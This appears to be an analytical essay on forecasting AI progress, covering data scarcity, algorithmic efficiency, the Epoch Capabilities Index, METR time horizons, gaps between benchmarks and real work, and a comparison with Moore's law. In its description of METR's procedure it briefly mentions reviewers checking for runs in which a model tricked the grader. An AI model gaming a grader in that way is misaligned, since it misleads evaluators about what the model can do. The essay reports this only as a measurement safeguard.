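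A larger model also learns more from each token, but this has a limit too. Dwarkesh notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that, under the Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model given unlimited parameters would still need about a tenth of the text to reach the same loss. The formula's published constants give an 8.5-fold reduction, and the refitted constants give a 7-fold one. By Dwarkesh's comparison, people encounter perhaps 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. If that comparison is fair, the present kind of scaling can't close the gap.

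Better training methods might make up for some of the shortage of data. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made models worse, because they began to memorise it. A penalty on large parameter values, about 30 times stronger than usual, prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The paper estimated that the combined method, taken to its limit, would need 5.2 times less data than the ordinary method to reach the same loss. Training one small model to imitate the group kept most of the benefit. Nobody has shown that the result holds with a million times as much text, but if it does, developers could use spare compute to make up for limited data.

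The other hope for more training data is text written by models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Training only on web pages that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the originals. But mixing about one-third rephrased text with original web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. Textbook-style text generated by a model did worse, and training on it alone gave a notably higher loss. Synthetic text therefore seems to be a useful supplement to human text, but not a replacement for it.

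Reinforcement learning also generates data, as Dwarkesh observes, but it needs answers that are easy to check. For other tasks, companies pay experts to write examples and marking schemes, and even advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files. The industry that supplies this data earns billions of dollars a year. Developers are therefore unlikely to run out of data altogether, but they will increasingly have to pay for each skill separately, and loss curves fitted to web text don't account for that cost.

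### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by how much compute they save. A new method that reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute is three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. Published estimates of the gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

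The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It fitted a scaling law that includes the date as a variable to the losses of more than 200 models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The range is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The paper attributed more of the total improvement to more compute than to better algorithms.

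The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took a score on a broad index of capabilities and looked for the least training compute anyone had used to reach it, year by year. This measures how much compute followers need to catch up. Scores benefit from post-training, which loss does not measure, and from imitating better models. A small model that learns from a large model's answers benefits from the large model's training, but the calculation includes only the small model's own compute. Dwarkesh thinks imitation is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, since anyone can collect answers through a public service, while training tricks stay secret.

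Forecasts of when today's abilities will become cheap should therefore use a figure closer to the high one. The low figure is safer for forecasting progress at the frontier, because frontier models have no stronger model to imitate.

Even the low figure may not be a steady rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the separate inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. By training small models with and without each one, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions, taken from the literature, contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer has a steeper scaling curve than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, so its advantage is much larger in large experiments than in small ones. Allowing for this, they could account for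 a 6,930-fold gain.

Comparing two designs only at a small scale can miss an improvement that grows with compute. Suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at some small scale, and from there the loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.04) for the old one and C^(−0.05) for the new. With 10,000 times more compute, the new design does as well as the old one would with 100,000 times more, a tenfold advantage. With 100 million times more, the advantage is a hundredfold.

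If much of what looks like algorithmic progress appears only because developers keep training larger models, it will slow down when growth in compute slows.

### Effective compute when growth slows

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, independently and at constant rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It then takes log 100 / log 15, or 1.7 years, to grow a hundredfold. If compute doubles each year instead, the same gain takes 2.6 years. The table gives the years needed under other assumptions about efficiency.

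| Growth in efficiency per year | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a severe slowdown in compute growth delays the next hundredfold increase by less than a year. This assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on compute growth, which Gundlach and colleagues' result casts doubt on. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so slower growth in chips means slower growth in experiments. If efficiency gains fell to 1.5-fold a year as a result, the wait would be 4.2 years, two and a half times as long as now.

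Under the published Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold gain in effective compute only halves the reducible loss, so it isn't a hundredfold gain in ability.

### AI systems that improve AI

Automating AI research could instead speed up progress. The table shows how large the effect might be. If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic research, two years of threefold gains would fit into one, and efficiency would grow ninefold a year. Even if compute only doubled each year, the next hundredfold increase would take 1.6 years, slightly less than at today's assumed rates.

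Pachocki thinks AI research could speed up as suddenly as mathematics did at OpenAI. In OpenAI's post, he notes that deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and a system that can find overlooked ideas in mathematics might also find them in deep learning. He singles out research on pretraining methods because a better method improves every model trained afterwards.

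The analogy is weaker than it looks because a mathematician or a program can check a proof without training a model, while most ideas about pretraining need experiments, as he concedes. If the important inventions resemble the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, small experiments may not reveal them. An automated researcher would then have to wait for the same scarce chips as a human. But it could choose its experiments better, which may help a lot when most ideas fail.

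So far there is more evidence that AI helps with this research than that it has changed the trend, since OpenAI credits automation with the smaller part of its 2026 acceleration. Pachocki also doubts that alignment and monitoring will advance fast enough for developers to use the full potential speed-up.

### Is scaling reaching its limits?

Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion and appeared only months earlier. Many techniques behind recent gains also need little training compute. She concludes that simply making models bigger is a poor strategy, and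 that the field's faith in size has crowded out other research.

Her examples are good evidence that parameter counts mislead, but weaker evidence that compute does. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, over four times Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, it therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, even though it had a twentieth of the parameters. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained in the same way, was clearly better than the small one. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, but more compute still improves performance when the methods are the same.

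Grok 4 supports Hooker's argument better. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI had tried to make up for inferior algorithms by spending more. This suggests that compute has little value without good methods, and Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that the reverse is often true too.

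Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind the AI100 report, a survey of the field that Stanford publishes every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all twelve of the report's takeaways. The first is that scaling powered the main advances since 2021 but "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and inference. According to Constantin, the panel cited a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more from now on.

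Estimates of the remaining text, the growth of over-training and the sums developers pay for expert examples all support the claim about data. The claim about compute is true in that chips were short and costs were high, but when the report appeared, Anthropic was quadrupling its spending each year and the biggest data centres were still growing rapidly. The claim about a shift toward reasoning fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. OpenAI published those losses in the same month as the report, probably too late for the panel to consider them.

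A constraint makes each further step more expensive but doesn't stop progress outright, and developers may keep paying for a while. The panel seems to accept this, because its last takeaway is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the previous five if the current pace continues.

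## Trends in capability over time, and how they compare with real work

Two measures of capability cover enough years to show a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete. Both have risen steadily for years, and faster since 2024. But both are based mostly on tasks that a program can grade, and recent data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that progress on ordinary work looks different.

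### Why single benchmarks make short trend lines

A benchmark can track progress only while models get some of its questions right and others wrong. On MMLU, the set of exam questions that DeepMind used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, random guessing would score 25 percent. Timothy B. Lee lists scores of 32.4 percent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93 percent, and developers have stopped reporting their results. A line through the 2020 and 2023 scores would have reached 100 percent in 2024.

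Scores on newer benchmarks can go from near zero to near the maximum within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 percent. A forecaster in March had only scores near zero, with no trend to extrapolate, and by September the top score could barely rise any further. The September score also depended on the software used with the model. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software OpenAI had designed to manage its context, but 62.7 percent on the same day with the foundation's standard software.

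People who build tests also find it hard to predict how long the tests will stay unsolved. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a cybersecurity test that it expected no model released in 2026 to solve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year, had failed every time.

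Second Thoughts argues that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of models several years away, because nobody has yet written benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. A long trend line therefore needs a scale that connects old tests to new ones.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI builds its index by assuming that one number can describe each model's capability and another each benchmark's difficulty. The expected score is then

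score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, looking for the values that best reproduce a large table of actual scores. The next table shows what the formula gives for two made-up benchmarks, with difficulties of 130 and 150 and a = 0.2.

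| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 155 | 99% | 73% |

The easier benchmark separates the first two models well, and the harder one separates the last two. The middle model has an informative score on both, which links the benchmarks and lets Epoch AI place the first and last models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

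But a single number hides differences between kinds of work. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167. So the model that leads the index isn't the best at every kind of work, and a forecast of the index shouldn't be treated as a forecast of any particular skill.

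### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This measure puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long people take to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained and has a result that a program can grade.
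2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate.
3. Each model attempts every task six times, with tools for running code. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the grader instead of doing the task.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.
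5. METR plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

The curve in the fourth step has the form

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, which is what makes the fit worth doing.

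The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time a model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of newcomers, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

The table lists horizons for some models that set records. Most come from Timothy B. Lee's account of METR's measurements.

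| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In its first paper, METR found that constant doubling fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also considered an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off. But the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. The good fit is therefore weak evidence about how much longer the doubling will last.

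### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks the model mostly solves and tasks it mostly fails. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and there were few of them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR had to guess human times more often for the long tasks.

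This problem is worse because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the published horizons imply that doubling the length of a task the model completes 50 percent of the time lowers its success rate only to about 40 percent. So if METR's few long tasks happened to be slightly easier than typical ones, and this raised the measured success rate by 10 percentage points, the estimated horizon would be about twice as long.

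In May 2026 METR added a notice that horizons above 16 hours measured with that set of tasks are unreliable. In March it had corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, which is small next to the other uncertainties, since a horizon that doubles every 131 days recovers from a 20 percent drop in about six weeks.

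Adding longer tasks is the obvious solution, but it is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to do it. METR expanded its suite in January 2026, but already described the new version as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

METR published another expansion on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer ones, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks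 that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Did progress speed up?

Both measures show faster growth since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

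The two measures agree quite well. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, as a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. The timing also fits the appearance of the first reasoning models in late 2024.

This agreement makes a real change in 2024 more likely than noise, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the measures cover many of the same models and similar kinds of tasks. Anyone who looks for a bend in a noisy series can also usually find a date that fits one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up depended on only six data points. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) replaced its task suite in January,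 the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though models were not improving any faster. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that progress has accelerated, a researcher needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and no measure of AI capability has that property. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take more or less real improvement than going from 100 hours to 200. These measures can rank models, but a steeper line may only mean that the test's units became easier to gain. Claims about the speed of "AI progress" in general are therefore hard to support, but a forecaster can still extrapolate task length to estimate when a model will finish week-long programming tasks,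 whether or not task length tracks intelligence.

A second possible break dates from October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation described earlier, used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval excludes 1, so random scatter is unlikely to explain the change.

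The comparison could still be misleading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index, which covers easily checked tasks, may exaggerate the improvement. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. I think the 2024 change is probably real for easily checked tasks, but the 2025 change is a finding about one company and needs confirmation elsewhere.

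### Extending the line

Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 grows steadily for two years (730 days), a doubling time of 89 days gives 8.2 doublings and a horizon of about 3,500 hours (12 × 2^8.2).

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Doublings in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 8.2 | 3,500 hours | 88 |
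| 131 days | since 2023 | 5.6 | 570 hours | 14 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | 3.7 | 160 hours | 4 |

All three rates come from the same chart, but one predicts that models will complete a month's work and another that they will complete almost two years' work. The starting value adds nearly as much uncertainty. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours grows to roughly 250 to 3,100 hours.

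GPT-6 Astra allows a rough early check of the three rates. It appeared about seven months after Opus 4.6, when the rates predicted horizons of about 62, 36 and 25 hours. A working week is 40 hours, which is closest to the middle prediction. One model can't show which rate is right, especially since METR changed its tasks in between. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40, but by March she thought this was much too low.

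How far the trend in time horizons can be extrapolated depends on what has driven it. Training compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019, so we can't tell from these trends alone how much of the growth in horizons came from compute. Suppose the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, perhaps because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to twofold a year, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 304. Going from 12 hours to 160 hours would then take a little over three years instead of 16 months. The delay would be greater for longer horizons, because each additional doubling would also take longer.

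*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to the rapid increase in reinforcement learning compute, the one-time gain described earlier, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not clearly begun by November. A doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) is longer than one of 89 days, but the January update shows that new tasks alone can change the estimate by that much.

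After its work at Anthropic, METR estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to researchers' use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also considered hiring, new data and a single research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

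### What 50 percent success leaves out

A model that fails half the time is a poor substitute for a person, and requiring more reliability makes the time horizon much shorter. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the logistic curve, so we can calculate the horizons it implies at higher success rates.

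| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation that nobody should take literally. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. But the table shows why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm over the Mythos result in May 2026. He argued that reliability is the main problem with these systems and that a chart of 50 percent success doesn't measure it.

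METR usually answers that the 80 percent horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50 percent horizon, from a lower level. That has been true over several years, but not for every model. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 percent horizon, while its 80 percent horizon was about the same as those of older models.

The success rate behind a 50 percent horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in how reliably the model completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can do much better than 50 percent. But running the model again helps only on the tasks with mixed results, so repeated attempts can't turn a 50 percent horizon into a 99 percent one.

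### Tests against real work

METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Its researchers rated the longer tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. He also thinks that the group of people whose completion times were used to measure task length was too small and unrepresentative.

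Passing an automated test doesn't guarantee usable work. METR found that scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In one of its studies, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because of problems the tests did not cover.

METR has also tried to measure directly how AI affects working programmers. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. That result is now old, and METR has struggled to update it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that developers have become so reliant on AI that they refuse to work without it, which leaves no proper comparison group. METR believes that productivity is improving but says this design can no longer measure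 it reliably. Asking people how much faster they work is not an adequate substitute. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two.

Data from inside AI companies can avoid this problem, because they record what happens when researchers give agents their actual work. Naam calculated an 80 percent horizon from OpenAI's and Google's published figures. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. The ECI rule of thumb would predict roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted.

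OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates that allow a rough check of the growth rate. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures, assuming task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
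| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon was on course to double in about a year and a half. The 80 percent values are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the first two rows, though the October value matches Naam's. If this pattern is right, agents have become much better at occasionally finishing long jobs but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

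The tasks may also have changed. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. The averages also cover very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

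In other tests of real work, the best models also fell short of good employees. For Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgment, and no program can check the answers.

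METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compares models with people by cost. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would make the same progress on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget, but not above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed around 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1 percent faster. The models could spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an already highly optimised program. Their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The agents did poorly even though a program can grade this task exactly, probably because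 most of the work is finding untried ideas.

### How forecasters answer the gap

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own researchers know their code. Naam notes that METR estimated the difference in completion time at up to tenfold. If the full factor of ten applied, his gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about 3 and 4. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before Naam's post, gave a figure close to this. It estimated that horizons on internal company tasks were a half to a third of those on METR's suite, and reported no sign that this gap was growing quickly.

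The same post argues that METR's suite understates some abilities. It estimates that the 50 percent horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times METR's figure; its author had expected a factor of four. By these ratios, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked software tasks and 4 to 6 hours on a company's internal tasks. Because the horizon depends on the kind of work, forecasters have to specify which kind they mean. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

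A fixed gap also matters less when growth is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam concedes this. His stronger claim is that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. If that continues, the gap will widen, and forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as a stand-in for performance in real jobs will become less accurate each year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario that he criticises, has used METR's trend in this way. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

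OpenAI's figures suggest that the answer depends on how much reliability a job needs. An agent that succeeds half the time is valuable when its user can tell quickly whether it succeeded, and OpenAI's researchers seem to value such agents. Their median use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30 percent of their team's compute. The 50 percent horizon is the relevant one for such work, and it is growing fast. Where checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, or a mistake would do serious harm, a forecaster should use the 80 percent horizon or a stricter one, and the internal data show much slower progress at those levels of reliability.

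## Moore's law and the record of extrapolated trends

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019. Forecasters who want to extend the trend much further often point to Moore's law, under which the number of components on a computer chip doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades. Moore's law is a real precedent, but Gordon Moore had to revise his forecast after ten years, a related trend in power use broke down in the mid-2000s, and chip makers needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace. Economists and physicists have also tested how well similar trends predict progress in other technologies, and forecasts of AI progress now have a short track record.

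### What Moore predicted

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, forecast the number of components per chip at which each component costs least to make. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so beyond some point the cost per component rises. In 1965 that point was about 50 components. It had roughly doubled each year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

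Moore had only about four years of doubling to extrapolate from, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, but he also checked that his forecast was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million per square inch, so 65,000 of them would need only about a quarter of a square inch. The newspaper counts nine doublings over the following decade, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about two.

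By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the increase since 1959 into its causes. The last column of the table gives his view of what each cause could still contribute.

| Cause | Increase, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Moore's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | same pace |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5 | same pace |
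| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100-fold | 6.7 | at most another 4-fold |
| All three | about 65,000-fold | 16 | a doubling every two years by about 1980 |

Clever design had contributed the most to the growth in components per chip, mainly because designers had cut the area they wasted on insulation and wiring. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted area left to remove, so Moore lowered his forecast from a doubling every year to one every two years.

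The two remaining causes had together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or one doubling every 20.6 months. The average from 1975 to 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times, was one every 21 months. The match is this close partly by luck, because chips might not have kept growing and lines shrinking at the same rates for thirty years. But a forecaster who extended the overall trend in 1975 would have predicted a thousandfold increase by 1985, whereas a doubling every 21 months gives about fiftyfold. That trend had fitted well for 16 years, and its shape did not show that growth was about to slow.

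### What ended first

Moore noted in 1965 that smaller components could run faster without using more power per unit of area. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30 percent, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and the capacitance of each falls by about 30 percent. If they also lower the voltage by 30 percent, they can raise the switching frequency by about 40 percent and each transistor still uses only half as much power, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces no more heat.

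In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays the same in this example, each transistor uses as much power as before and the heat from each unit of area doubles. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

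The number of components on a chip kept growing, although the growth has since slowed. But many people knew Moore's law as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months, and single processors were no longer improving at that rate. AI forecasters could make the same mistake by treating loss, benchmark scores and useful work as one trend.

### What kept it going

Moore's law needed a growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity per researcher across other industries, products and firms. Chip density kept growing at a steady rate because the rise in research effort roughly offset the fall in productivity per researcher.

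Expectations also helped. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's 1975 forecast a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that became one of the industry's driving principles. A company that expected its competitors to meet the next doubling had to plan to meet it too. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps with target component sizes and dates, so that factory equipment makers could start work years ahead.

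### How close the analogy with AI is

Moore's law is a trend over time, so it resembles the growth of training compute and time horizons more than it resembles a scaling law. It would have failed if chip makers had stopped investing, whereas a scaling law could still be accurate if developers stopped building larger models.

The AI trends also depend on rising investment, but that investment is growing much faster. If Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold increase took about 45 years, research effort grew by 6 or 7 percent a year, and each two-year doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the last. The cost of a frontier training run has recently grown about 3.5-fold a year, or 18-fold in a little over two years. At that rate, each doubling of training compute makes a run about 70 percent more expensive. Comparing numbers of researchers with the cost of training runs is rough, but it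 suggests that Moore's law lasted so long partly because the industry could afford the extra effort, and that the present growth in training compute can't last nearly as long if costs keep rising this fast.

Expectations drive investment in AI as they did in chip making. Developers order chips because they expect larger models to be better, and suppliers build factories because they expect the orders. Investors who expect a slowdown can also cause one by spending less. But chip makers could specify the line width they needed in a given year, so engineers knew what to build. AI developers can schedule chip purchases in the same way, but nobody can specify which improvements would let a model complete month-long tasks. Moore's law is therefore a better analogy for training compute than for time horizons.

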